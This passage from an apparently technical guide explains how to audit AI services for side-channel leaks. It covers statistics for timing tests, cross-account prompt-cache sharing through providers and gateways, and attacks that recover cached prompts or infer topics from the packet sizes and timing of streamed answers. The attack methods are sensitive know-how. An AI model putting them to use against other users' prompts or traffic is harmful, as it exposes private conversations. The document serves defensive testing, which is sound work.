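The two *z* values come from the normal distribution. For a two-sided test, the first is 1.96 at the 5% level and 5.73 at 10⁻⁸. The second is 1.28 for 90% power, so the test should detect a leak of the stated size nine times out of ten. For Abu Bakar's quiet server, with an unrounded *d* of 0.7789, the calculation at the 5% level is 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ 0.7789² ≈ 34.6, rounded up to 35 measurements in each group. The figures for the loaded server use a *d* of 0.2109.

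| Condition | *d* | Per group at the 5% level | Per group at 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.78 | 35 | 163 |
| Two background workers | 0.21 | 473 | 2,212 |

The number of measurements needed grows with the inverse square of *d*, so halving *d* quadruples it. At the middle level of load in the alternating experiment, *d* was 0.03, and the same calculation gives about 19,000 measurements per group at the 5% level.

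A null result may therefore show only that the sample was too small. With 250 measurements per group and the 10⁻⁸ threshold, the same approximation gives a more than 99% chance of detecting the quiet leak, but a less than 1 in 1,000 chance of detecting the loaded leak. Real audits have missed such effects. Gu and colleagues found no significant timing difference at DeepSeek, even though the provider's token counts confirmed that prompts were hitting the cache. A useful report of a null result includes the effect sizes the test could have detected. With 234 measurements per group at the 5% level, a null result is reasonable evidence against a *d* of 0.3 or more under the tested load, but only weak evidence against a *d* of 0.1.

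The formula assumes independent measurements and roughly normal averages. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a rank test or an analysis of paired differences needs a different number of measurements, and a leak that affects only the slowest replies may need many more. The tester also has to guess *d* in advance, usually from a pilot. *SILENT* (Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) recommends a pilot of at least 100 measurements for its own statistical test. For a small leak in cryptographic code, its planning method recommended 785 measurements to reach a 90% detection rate, but tests of that size detected the leak only 69% of the time. For a website whose login time revealed whether a username existed, the test needed 1,500 measurements on the same machine, not the planned 1,002, and about 7,000 over a wide-area network, not 1,846. It makes sense to treat the calculated number as a minimum.

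Correlated measurements can produce a false alarm. A burst of traffic may slow ten neighbouring requests together, and those ten timings contain much less information than ten taken on different days. An analysis that ignores this underestimates the noise. Dunsche and colleagues re-examined data from mbedTLS, an encryption library, in which an earlier tool had reported a leak that nobody could find in the code. When they accounted for the strong correlation between measurements, they no longer detected a leak. A simple precaution is to divide the test into separate runs and compare the results of whole runs, as Abu Bakar did.

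Running many tests causes a similar problem. Twenty independent tests of a leak-free system at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the twenty would use a threshold of 0.25%.

Very large samples can make a trivial difference statistically significant. Dunsche and colleagues ask the tester to choose the largest harmless difference in advance, and their test reports a leak only if the evidence shows that the real difference exceeds it. They warn that running an ordinary test and then discarding small differences doesn't protect against false alarms as well. For an AI service, a sensible limit depends on the observer. A difference of one millisecond might be harmless over the internet but useful to a program on the same machine.

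### Allow for how rare the secret is

When a detector looks for something rare, most of its positive results can be wrong even if its error rates are low. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* describes a detector that decides whether a particular token is in a server's cache. With one measurement per decision, it caught 88% of cached tokens and wrongly flagged 10% of uncached ones. With ten, it caught 99% and wrongly flagged 0.3%.

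Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 candidates and only one is real. The better detector will probably flag the real one, which counts as 0.99 correct alarms on average. It will also flag about 999 × 0.003 = 3 of the others. The proportion of alarms that are correct is therefore

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 3.00) ≈ 25%.

Fewer than 1% of the single-measurement detector's alarms are correct. The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how many candidates are real. If one in ten were real, 97% of the better detector's alarms would be correct.

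A laboratory test can overstate how well a real attack would work, because testers usually plant the secret in half of the trials to keep the two groups the same size. If 99.7% of a detector's alarms are correct in such a test, about three out of four will be wrong for an attacker who tests 1,000 candidates to find one secret. A report should therefore give the true-positive and false-positive rates separately, along with a realistic estimate of how often the secret is present.

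Repeating the measurement reduces errors less than it would if each result were independent. If the ten measurements behind each decision had been independent, requiring at least six to indicate a hit would have cut the false-positive rate from 10% to about 0.015%. The reported rate was 20 times higher, probably because the same disturbance often affected several measurements in a row. On a shared cache, the attacker's first probe can also spoil the later ones.

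If one candidate in 1,000 is real and a detector catches 99% of real cases, it needs a false-positive rate of about 0.011% for 90% of its alarms to be correct. When a tester sees no false alarms in *n* independent leak-free trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false-positive rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.011% would therefore take about 27,000 such trials without a false alarm.

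## Test whether one user can detect another user's cached prompts

A shared cache leaks if text sent from one account speeds up a later request from another. The previous section described the basic comparison. Here, the tester owns both accounts and uses account A as the victim and account B as the attacker.

### Who may share a cache

The result depends on which two accounts the tester chooses, because providers differ in which accounts share a cache. Gu and colleagues distinguish three levels of sharing, and resellers add a fourth.

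| Who shares the cache | Accounts to test with | What a cache hit reveals |
|---|---|---|
| One user | The same account twice | Nothing about anyone else |
| One organisation | Two members of the organisation | A colleague sent the text |
| Everyone | Accounts in two unrelated organisations | Some customer of the provider sent the text |
| Customers of a reseller | Two accounts with the reseller | Someone in the reseller's pool sent the text |

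A cache is safe to share within one trust domain, meaning a group of users who may safely learn that one of them sent a given text. Providers have a commercial reason to share caches more widely, since different users' prompts often begin with the same text. *CacheSolidarity* (2026), a proposed defence, cites measurements in which reuse across users reached 30%.

The provider's documentation shows which users should share a cache. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101*, only members of the same organisation share one. Sun and colleagues report that Anthropic's own API keeps a separate cache for each workspace, a subdivision of an organisation, while Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud keep one cache per organisation for the same models. A tester therefore has to check each route to a model separately.

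### A timing audit of 17 providers

Gu and colleagues used prompts of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces in their audit. Common tokenizers turn each letter into one token, so all the prompts contain the same number of tokens. The chance that two of them share even their first 15 letters is below 10⁻²⁵, so a cache hit can't come from an unrelated user's prompt.

To produce a cache hit, the victim account sends a random prompt 1 to 25 times. The attacker account then sends a prompt with the same first 4,750 tokens and a different ending. To produce a cache miss, the audit sends a fresh random prompt. Gu and colleagues collected 250 timings of each kind in random order and compared them using the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the 10⁻⁸ threshold described earlier.

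The audit started with the narrowest level of sharing and widened it step by step:

1. One account repeats its own prompt exactly.
2. The same account sends a prompt with the same opening and a new ending.
3. Two members of one organisation send prompts with the same opening.
4. Two accounts in different organisations do so.

Gu and colleagues moved to the next level only after detecting caching at the one before. They skipped the third level if a provider had no organisations feature or they couldn't access it. Testing in this order saves money, and the earlier levels serve as positive controls if the test finds no sharing between two organisations.

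From the second level on, the auditors tried one victim request, then five, then 25, and stopped at the first significant result. They divided the significance threshold by three to allow for the three attempts. With 25 victim requests, a test uses 250 × (25 + 1 + 1) × 5,000 ≈ 34 million prompt tokens, which cost between $1.69 and $8.44 for the chat models in the audit.

In September and early October 2024, Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of 17 providers. Seven of these each shared a cache among all their customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, this applied to an embedding model, which converts text into numbers for uses such as search. Customers using OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini or Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within their organisation. This matched both companies' documentation, which is good evidence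 that the method works.

On most services, one request from the victim was enough to detect the leak. The embedding models at OpenAI and Azure took 25, possibly because those services send requests at random to several servers with separate caches. A tester who sent the text only once might have missed the leak there.

It was harder to tell a cache hit from a miss with one timing than to detect the leak with hundreds. Average precision, a score for how well one timing identifies a hit, was mostly around 0.8, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It was fairly stable for prompts longer than about 1,000 tokens and fell towards chance for very short ones.

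The audit also revealed that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small must be a "decoder-only" model, in which no token depends on later ones. OpenAI had not disclosed this. The model reused results for a shared opening when the ending changed, which works only with this design. Anyone can run this test from one account, so giving each customer a separate cache doesn't prevent it.

These results are out of date and don't show how any of these providers behaves today. At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues contacted them, and OpenAI fixed the sharing in its embedding model. *From Models to Services*, a survey from November 2026, still cites the old numbers in its account of attacks on shared caches.

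### Sharing through a gateway

A year later, *CacheProbe* described a similar test of OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, run between 12 November and 8 December 2025. It compared three ways of reaching each provider: directly, through the gateway OpenRouter with OpenRouter's own credentials, and through OpenRouter with each user's own credentials. The prompts were 4,096 tokens long, and each probe matched the first 3,891 tokens of the victim's prompt. Each comparison used 250 pairs of timings and the same 10⁻⁸ threshold. The study also recorded the number of cached tokens that some providers reported in their replies.

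The table gives the results for pairs of different accounts.

| Route | Groq | Fireworks | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | *p* = 0.0083, no cached tokens reported | *p* = 0.61 | *p* = 0.69, no cached tokens reported |
| OpenRouter's credentials | *p* = 0.0017, cached tokens in every reply that gave a count | *p* = 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | *p* = 0.61, cached tokens in 4.8% of replies |
| Users' own credentials | *p* = 0.69, no cached tokens reported | *p* = 0.61 | *p* = 0.16, no cached tokens reported |

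The study found no cache sharing between accounts that used the providers directly. Through OpenRouter, it found sharing at all three providers when OpenRouter used its own credentials, but none when users supplied theirs, probably because each provider treated all of OpenRouter's customers as one organisation.

The strength of the evidence differs among the three providers. The Fireworks result is based on a very clear timing difference, and the Groq result on token counts. For OpenAI, 4.8% is far below the 50% that *CacheProbe* normally requires to report a detection by token count. But a long random text should never hit the cache by accident, so even a few hits suggest that some requests shared a cache.

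The paper's text gives *p*-values from 0.13 to 0.69 for direct tests between accounts, but its table gives 0.0083 for Groq. That value is significant at the usual 5% level, but not after correcting for the study's 18 comparisons, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0028. The best evidence that Groq kept the two accounts separate is that Groq reported no cached tokens.

### Why timing needs a second signal

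Some services cache prompts without reliably responding faster. The slower cache hits mentioned earlier came from one account repeatedly sending its own text directly to Groq. *CacheProbe* doesn't explain why they were slower. Groq may send matching requests to the server that already holds the text, and they may sometimes wait there for longer than the cache saves.

At OpenAI, token counts confirmed that an account was hitting its own cache, but the timing test did not detect the hits (*p* = 0.13). A tester who measured only response times would have concluded that there was no cache. The same timing test can't show that two accounts have separate caches, because it would also have missed hits on a shared cache.

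Measurements from early 2026 give an idea of how large the signal is in production. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) ran a research agent with 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions on four models then in commercial use. They compared several caching strategies, with 40 sessions for each. The table shows the reduction in average time to first token under the best strategy for each model.

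| Model | Reduction from caching |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% |

The saving grows with the length of the cached text. With 50,000 tokens, GPT-4o's median time to first token fell from 4,290 ms to 1,699 ms, a difference that is easy to detect. Lumer and colleagues also tried 500-token prompts, which are too short for these providers to cache. On three of the models, runs with caching switched on were still 10 to 18% slower, so ordinary variation in that experiment was as large as some of the savings in the table. The study measured each account's hits on its own text, but a hit on another customer's text should save about as much time.

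If the provider reports the number of cached tokens, that number is the best signal to use alongside response time. A discounted price for cached input can serve the same purpose. Gu and colleagues also noticed that when the response time of OpenAI's embedding model suggested a cache hit, each number in its output shifted by roughly 0.00001 to 0.0001.

If a token count reveals another customer's text, the service leaks even when response times reveal nothing, and equalising response times alone will not fix it. A provider that removes the count may still leak through timing.

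### Which credential reaches the provider

*CacheProbe* showed that sharing depended on whose credentials OpenRouter used. But switching credentials can also change which servers handle a request and how the gateway routes it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues changed these factors one at a time. They used the four-request sequence described earlier (A sends a text, B sends it, A repeats it, and B sends something unrelated) and recorded the number of cached tokens for each reply. A shared cache gives counts such as 0, 1408, 1408, 0, while separate caches give 0, 0, 1408, 0.

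Sun and colleagues first set up five open-source gateways (NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API), each with two customers sharing one provider credential. All five let one customer detect the other's cached prompts, with both OpenAI and Anthropic. By default, none of them chooses a credential based on the customer, so an operator has to configure that separation. When the researchers gave each NewAPI and LiteLLM customer an independent provider account, the sharing stopped, and customers could still get cache hits on their own prompts.

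Fifteen trials, run in random order, tested one provider directly rather than through a gateway. The second customer's request hit the first customer's cached text in 5 of 5 trials when both used the same provider account and the same label for dividing the cache. Changing either the account or the label reduced this to 0 of 5. However, the provider doesn't promise that the label works as a security boundary, so customers can't rely on it as they can on a separate account.

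On one OpenRouter route, the second customer's request hit the first customer's cached prompt in 5 of 5 trials when both used OpenRouter's credentials, and in 0 of 5 when each used their own. This rules out a single cache shared among all the provider's customers, since the hits would then have continued with separate credentials.

Whether customers share a cache can also depend on the path a request takes through a gateway. When a gateway chose between two credentials at random, customers shared a cache in all three trials where both got the same credential and in none of the three where they got different ones. In a chain of two gateways, the second could overwrite the customer label that the first had added, and the leak returned. Sub2API leaked through one of its connections to a provider but not through another. A test result therefore applies only to the path tested, and the tester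 should repeat the test for each endpoint and fallback route.

Sun and colleagues then looked at 28 popular models on OpenRouter, using its rankings for the week from 26 July to 1 August 2026. They found sharing on at least one route for 12 models, which accounted for 33.7% of the token volume of all 28. One model showed no sharing on the route they tested. Another 11 gave inconclusive results, so they can't be counted as safe, and the researchers did not test the other four. The results also come from one pair of accounts, and another pair might have been assigned different credentials.

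Large gateways can't fully solve the problem by creating more accounts. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and doesn't let customers create additional organisations themselves, while Anthropic allows up to 100 workspaces in an organisation. A gateway with more than 100 customers on these routes therefore can't give each one a boundary that the provider enforces, unless customers bring their own credentials.

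### Confirming a known text and recovering an unknown one

All of these audits test for text that the second account already has. Recovering an unknown text one continuation at a time is much harder, but three studies have done it on servers the researchers controlled.

| Study | What it recovered | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|
| *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* | Up to 81 tokens of a system prompt | Similar prompts to learn from, a local server and a way to clear its cache |
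| *InputSnatch* | The exact disease in 62% of medical queries | The application's template and similar queries to learn from |
| *I Know What You Asked* | 81% of prompts in full | A server that gives priority to requests matching its cache |

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* targeted 200 system prompts drawn from a collection of more than 350,000. The attacker trained a model on the rest of the collection to predict likely continuations. Each guess required 20 timings, ten of the guess itself and ten of a prompt known to be uncached. Recovering a token took an average of 5.57 guesses, or about 111 requests. The 81-token recovery was exceptional and took 10,260 requests. Even among the more successful half of the targets, the attacker recovered an average of fewer than 12 tokens.

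The attacker also had to clear the cache to remove traces of earlier guesses. On the test server, this took 15 unrelated requests and about five seconds. It would probably be much harder on a large service with more memory and many servers.

The attacker in *InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) started with much more knowledge. The researchers simulated a medical service in which every prompt followed the same form, with fields such as age, gender and disease. The attacker knew the form and guessed one field at a time. This worked much better for the disease than for the symptoms, which were recovered exactly in only 13.5% of cases. The guessing model was trained on the same collection of doctor-patient conversations that supplied many of the test cases, so it may do worse on real users.

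The third attack relies on the order of replies rather than precise timing. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, used a feature of the serving program SGLang that moves a request forward in the queue if more of its opening is in the cache. They sent several guesses among a large number of identical dummy requests, and the reply to a correct guess came back before the replies to wrong ones. Network jitter that would hide a one-millisecond saving may not change this order, so tests of a server with such a queue need to check reply order as well as reply time.

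The study's often-quoted 95% success rate, for prompts about which the attacker knew nothing in advance, is an average over three collections of prompts and counts partial recoveries. The attack completely recovered 1,075 of 1,333 prompts (81%), but only 56 of 180 in the most irregular collection. The conditions favoured the attack, with one GPU, one other user, and an attacker who guessed prompts using the same model as the target. In a separate experiment, the attack recovered much less text once more than 200 simulated users were active. Wu and colleagues did not test the attack on a public cloud service.

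Attempts on commercial services have recovered far less. Gu and colleagues couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, and a single wrong token ends the attack. Sun and colleagues recovered eight planted tokens with 258 requests, including controls, but each position had only four possible words. They estimate that the same procedure would need 98,370 requests with 2,048 possible words at each position. The procedure also requires a provider that reports cached tokens individually. In their simulation, reporting in steps of eight tokens cut the number of positions an attacker could identify from 192 to 16 or 17.

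For most services, the main risk is that someone confirms a text they already have or picks the right one from a short list. Picking from a short list is a risk for applications that use a fixed template with a few private fields. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an attacker who knew the template of a fitness prompt recovered the user's gender, age, weight and height in 60 guesses. A tester can check for this by submitting the template with one of 20 invented values from account A, then trying to identify the value from account B. The text after the field should be the same for all 20 values and long enough to fill at least one cache block, since a short value on its own may not produce a hit.

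Semantic caches need a different test. They store complete answers and return them when a new question has a similar meaning, so a hit can skip the model and cut the response time from seconds to milliseconds. In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, a single trial distinguished hits from misses with 81.4% accuracy, and five trials raised this to 95.4%. Random letters are unsuitable here because they have no meaning to match. A tester can instead send an invented question from one account and a paraphrase of it from the other.

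### Deciding whether the service passes

The following criteria combine the token counts with the timing test. They assume that the two accounts belong to different trust domains.

| Result | What the tester observed |
|---|---|
| Fail | Account B repeatedly gets hits on new random texts that only A has sent, and no hits on unrelated texts. Either signal is enough. |
| Pass | A hits its own texts, B never hits A's texts, and the test had enough trials to detect the rate of sharing that matters. |
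| Inconclusive | A can't detect hits on its own texts, unrelated texts also appear to hit, the route changed during the test, or there were too few trials. |

The check on A's own texts is essential because caching is not guaranteed even within one account. OpenAI warns that continuing the same session does not ensure a hit. The planted text also has to be long enough to be cached. Lumer and colleagues list minimums of 1,024 tokens for the OpenAI and Anthropic models they tested and 4,096 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A test with a 1,000-token text would have found no leak on any of these models, even if users shared a cache.

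Some replies report cached tokens even when the text is new, perhaps because the provider adds its own instructions to each prompt. At one provider, Sun and colleagues found a background of 128 cached tokens, and 832 more when two teams used the same conversation identifier. The tester should measure this background with unrelated texts and count only the cached tokens above it.

The number of trials matters most when sharing is intermittent. Sun and colleagues tested two production services running Sub2API and saw cache hits between customers in only 2 of 9 valid trials on one and 1 of 8 on the other. If 4.8% of requests leak, as in the OpenRouter test of OpenAI, a tester who runs five trials has a 22% chance of finding at least one hit. Raising that chance to 95% takes 61 trials, assuming they are independent. When the service reports no token counts, the tester needs the larger samples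 calculated in the previous section.

Passing a timing test shows only that the service passes under the conditions tested. *CacheSolidarity* found that the strength of the timing signal depends on the length of the shared text, the model size, the load and the hardware. A service that passes with 1,000-token texts on a busy afternoon might still fail with 50,000-token documents at night.

Cache sharing within an organisation isn't a fault if the documentation describes it and every member may see the same material. It is a fault if some members shouldn't know what others are working on. A company could have this problem if its executives and other staff use the same account, even though the provider's cache works as documented.

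## Test what a network observer learns from streamed answers

Someone who can record a user's encrypted traffic doesn't need to share a cache with that user. TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, hides the words but not the time, size or direction of each packet. As McDonald and Bar Or explain, encryption adds roughly the same number of bytes to every message:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + constant.

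If a service sends each token in its own packet, an observer who subtracts the constant overhead from the packet's size learns how many characters the token has. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, used a language model to turn sequences of these lengths back into text. They accurately reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 53%.

That attack relies on packet size and needs no timing data. Many later studies give sizes and times to the same classifier and report a single result, which makes it hard to tell how much timing contributes. Testers need to measure the two separately because a defence may hide only one of them, as padding does when it hides packet sizes but leaves their timing unchanged.

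### How speculative decoding gives text a rhythm

Speculative decoding makes predictable passages arrive in larger groups of tokens. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for two services from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose model predicts several tokens at a time. In the example, four successive runs yield one, three, two and one tokens.

An observer can infer the number of tokens in each run from packet timing on DeepSeek's website and from packet size on its API. On the website, every token has its own packet, so the observer sees bursts of one, three, two and one packets with pauses between them. On the API, the tokens from one run share a packet, and the packets arrive at a steady pace but differ in size. A packet of 804 bytes is about three times as large as a one-token packet of 266 bytes, so it probably holds three tokens. Subtracting 264 bytes of formatting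 for each token leaves 12 characters of text.

The pattern is fairly specific to the text. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) sent 50 medical questions to a small model twice each and compared the number of tokens released per run. On a scale where 1 means two sequences of counts have the same shape, answers to the same question scored between 0.9 and 1, while answers to different questions scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

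### The first timing attacks on streamed answers

Carlini and Nasr were the first to attack language models through the timing of efficient inference. In their simplest experiment, a user asked for either the first 50 numbers in order or 50 random numbers. The observer had already sent each prompt 100 times and fitted a statistical model to the gaps between packets. With five efficient inference methods on open models, the observer could nearly always tell which prompt the user had sent.

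A harder experiment tested the classifier on unseen conversations about either medical advice or programming. After eight replies from the simulated user, the observer identified the topic correctly 89.5 to 99.8% of the time, depending on the inference method. The paper's abstract summarises this as a precision above 90%. Accuracy rose considerably in longer conversations because each answer added more timings.

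Commercial services gave weaker results on realistic tasks:

- **GPT-3.5.** Timing separated the two number prompts with 94.7% accuracy.
- **Claude 3 Opus.** Timing alone was right only 60% of the time, because the server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. When Carlini and Nasr used packet sizes to count the tokens, accuracy rose to 100%, so this result depends on both leaks.
- **The ChatGPT website.** Using timing and sizes together, they separated medical from programming questions with 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. They identified the language of a story, out of ten, about 49% of the time.

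The topic test on the website used only 40 questions, with 20 repetitions of each, so the classifier may partly have recognised the individual questions instead of their topics. All these models are now old, but the experiments suggest that optimisation made the leak worse. The GPT-4 release of June 2023 answered easy and hard prompts equally fast, while the April 2024 release was twice as fast on the easy ones.

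An active observer, such as the application owner described earlier, can collect more timings about the same secret. In one experiment, the user's prompt came from a known set of questions in a public collection. The attacker added instructions such as "speak like a pirate when answering", timed the answer to each version and combined the results. With 100 different instructions, the attacker identified the question every time on all five open systems.

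### A stricter definition of a safe stream

Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) analyse these leaks using indistinguishability, a concept from cryptography. By this standard, a stream is safe if an observer who knows that the user had one of two conversations can't tell from the traffic which one it was.

Cryptographers usually express this as a game. Applied to a streamed answer, it has four steps:

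1. The observer chooses two conversations, *m*₀ and *m*₁.
2. The service picks *b* = 0 or *b* = 1 at random and streams conversation *m*_b.
3. The observer receives the trace (*t*₁, *s*₁, *d*₁), …, (*t*ₙ, *s*ₙ, *d*ₙ), which gives the time, size and direction of each packet.
4. The observer guesses a value *b*′.

The observer's advantage is

|2 × Pr(*b*′ = *b*) − 1|.

An observer's advantage is 0 if they guess and 1 if they are always right. The stream is secure if no observer with realistic computing power has more than a negligible advantage. Carlini and Nasr use a similar game in which the observer decides whether a statement about the conversation is true, such as "this conversation concerns medical advice". Their 94.7% accuracy on GPT-3.5 corresponds to an advantage of 0.89.

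Encryption definitions of this kind normally require *m*₀ and *m*₁ to have the same length. Without that condition, an observer of a streamed answer could tell the two apart just by noting which conversation took longer. To rule this out, Carlini and Nasr limited answers to 150 tokens in their experiments on open models.

A service can fail this test badly and still expose little in practice, because real observers rarely know that the user had one of two particular conversations. The definition is most useful for judging defences, since a defence that passes protects every pair of topics, including pairs the tester didn't think of. Soleimani and colleagues found real services insecure by this standard. They worked out token sizes and which tokens came from speculative decoding, and used these to infer private attributes in medical and financial applications with 71 to 92% accuracy on a vLLM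 server and 50 to 90% on ChatGPT.

### Finding one sensitive topic among many

A more realistic observer looks for a sensitive topic among everything else people ask, as in the money-laundering study described earlier. McDonald and Bar Or sent each model 100 phrasings of their question, 100 times each, and mixed these requests with the 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. Extra spaces in the prompts prevented cache hits from affecting the timings. They tested the classifier on 20 phrasings that were not used to train it.

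Their main measure combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are really on the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. The area under the precision–recall curve, or AUPRC, averages precision over all levels of recall:

AUPRC = ∫₀¹ *P*(*r*) d*r*,

where *P*(*r*) is the precision at recall *r*. A perfect classifier scores 100%. Guessing scores about the same as the share of target conversations in the data, which was roughly half in this study.

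The best classifier for each model scored between 71.2% (Amazon's Nova Lite) and 100.0% (Mistral Large). According to the paper's text, 17 models scored above 98%, but its table lists only 13 with 98% or more, and the other four between 97.1% and 97.8%.

In the projection with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic, precision for eight models was 100% even at a recall of 50%. For four others, including OpenAI's o1-mini, it fell from 100% at a recall of 20% to 10.5% at a recall of 50%. That drop looks dramatic, but a single false alarm could explain it. If the test set held a fifth of the unrelated questions, or about 2,343, one false alarm at a recall of 50% gives a precision of

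0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10,000 ÷ 2,343) ≈ 10.5%.

So a projected precision of 100% probably means that the classifier raised no false alarms in about 2,343 conversations. Its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1 in 780. This is a weaker result than the earlier calculation gave, because that calculation assumed a test on all 11,716 questions.

The attack could also improve. In an extended test on GPT-4o with 121,111 conversations, AUPRC kept rising as the classifiers received more training data. McDonald and Bar Or didn't test conversations with several turns, which probably reveal more.

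### A large benchmark with few prompts

In September 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues published a benchmark of 60,000 exchanges with ten models, plus tasks that teams of AI agents carried out. They report higher accuracies in the abstract than in the main results in the body of the paper, and they don't explain the differences.

| What the observer infers | Guessing | Abstract | Main results in the body |
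|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 10 models answered | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Which of 6 kinds of prompt the user sent | 16.7% | 76.7% | 65.1% from all traffic, 67.4% from answers alone |
| Which of 10 tasks a team of agents carried out | 10% | Up to 90.7% | 85.3% or 86.0%, depending on how the agents communicate |

The number of multi-agent runs also differs. The abstract gives 2,838, while the methods section reports 4,070 successful runs, of which the researchers kept 3,970 with valid recordings.

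The 60,000 exchanges come from only 60 prompts, which the researchers sent to each of the ten models 100 times. The prompts were of six kinds, such as code generation and summarisation, with ten of each. In each round, the researchers trained the classifier on 48 prompts and tested it on the other 12, so its accuracy depends heavily on which few prompts represent each kind. They didn't test it on prompts outside the six kinds.

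The researchers hosted the ten models themselves, although the paper's title refers to cloud services. The models had about 3 to 15 billion parameters. For the agent tasks, the researchers captured traffic on an internal connection of the machine, where there was no internet jitter. These results are good evidence that the signal exists in the traffic, but weaker evidence of how well an observer could read it on a commercial service.

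Some kinds of prompt were much longer than others, so the encrypted request alone revealed the kind 51.7% of the time. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore ran a separate test that used only the answers, a check worth copying.

A newer dataset suggests that agent activity is harder to identify in more varied traffic. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,114 runs of agents that called models and used tools such as web search. In 72.7% of cases, the best of 13 existing methods identified which of five broad kinds of work an agent was doing. The experiments differ too much to compare this result directly with the benchmark's results on ten tasks.

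Li and colleagues also tried to detect malicious activity. All 13 methods were right more than 90% of the time, but seven missed more than half of the malicious runs. The test contained 189 harmless runs and 20 malicious ones, so a method that labeled every run harmless would have been right 90.4% of the time.

### What timing achieves without packet sizes

Three of these studies tested timing and packet size separately.

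| Study and task | Guessing | Timing alone | Packet size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues: which of 50 medical questions | 2% | 14.4% | 77.6% |
| McDonald and Bar Or: money laundering or not (AUPRC) | About 50% | 71% | 89% |
| Pouryousef and colleagues: which of 10 models | 10% | 66.5% | 87.8% |
| Pouryousef and colleagues: which of 6 kinds of prompt, from answers alone | 16.7% | 55.4% | 49.1% |

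The second row gives the mean over all 28 models for one of the three classifiers. The paper lists an "average" of 97.1% for packet size with that classifier, but that figure is close to the median. The mean of the individual scores is 89.4%.

Timing clearly leaks something in all four cases, though usually less than size. Its weakest result comes from the longest route, where Wei and colleagues placed the user more than 1,500 miles from the server and network delays disturbed the gaps between packets. When they simulated a busy server by adding random delays, the accuracy of the timing attack fell to 6.4%. Their packet size results didn't change, but the size method groups packets that arrive within 55 ms of each other, so real load might affect it too.

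On some services, timing was at least as informative as size. The same classifier as in the table scored 82% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with timing and 76% with size. Google's server sent nearly 18 tokens at a time, which hid the length of individual tokens but left the pace of the answer visible.

Zhang and colleagues' results for OpenAI's service conflict with the earlier results of Soleimani and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues tried to recognise ten medical topics from the number of tokens in each group. They succeeded 73% of the time on DeepSeek's website but only 11% of the time on the GPT-4o API, which is close to guessing. OpenAI may have changed how it generated or packaged tokens between the two studies. Adding the average token length raised accuracy on the API to 73%, so the API still leaked information through size.

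Zhang and colleagues reconstructed whole conversations. They collected example conversations with the network traffic each produced, found the examples whose traffic was closest to a victim's, and had a language model write text to fit the victim's traffic. They report recovering about 70% of the information in each conversation on average. However, they count a reconstruction as successful at 50% similarity in meaning, so a successful one can be far from an exact transcript.

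Speculative decoding can also leak text to an ordinary user. One variant, REST, drafts from a store of existing text, so any tokens that arrive as a group must appear in that store. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours by prompting the model to continue phrases they had already found. A store used for drafting should therefore contain only public text.

### How to run the test

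The tester can act as both user and observer by sending prompts from their own account and recording the traffic on their own device. Capturing other people's traffic is unnecessary and unacceptable.

1. **Choose the topic and the capture point.** Record the connection between the user's device and the application, because a company's server may repackage the answer before it reaches the user.
2. **Write varied prompts.** Use at least 100 phrasings of questions on the topic and several thousand different unrelated questions. The unrelated set should include close neighbours of the topic, such as questions about tax law if the topic is money laundering. Otherwise, the classifier may learn to recognise legal language in general.
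3. **Mix the prompts.** Send them in random order over at least two weeks. Give each request a fresh connection and a small variation, so that caching doesn't separate the groups.
4. **Hold out prompts and days.** Put every repetition of a phrasing in either the training set or the test set. Then train on the first week and test on the second.
5. **Train three classifiers.** Give one only the gaps between packets, one only their sizes, and one both. Use answers only, and cut them all to the same number of packets, or length will influence the result.
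6. **Run a negative control.** Split the unrelated conversations into two random groups and try to tell them apart. Accuracy well above 50% points to a fault in the test.
7. **Report errors as counts.** Give the number of unrelated conversations and false alarms alongside the recall.

The fourth step tests whether the observer can recognise a topic or only a particular prompt. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, an observer who had trained on the same 50 questions identified them almost perfectly with one method. With rephrased versions, accuracy fell to about 19 to 40%, depending on the method. When the training questions came from a separate list of common diseases, the observer named a disease with similar symptoms 23 to 36% of the time, compared with 6% for an informed guess.

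Testing the classifier on days left out of its training data shows how quickly the attack loses accuracy. Carlini and Nasr trained classifiers on one day's data and used them for a month. Accuracy stayed high for two Claude models and declined slowly for GPT-4.

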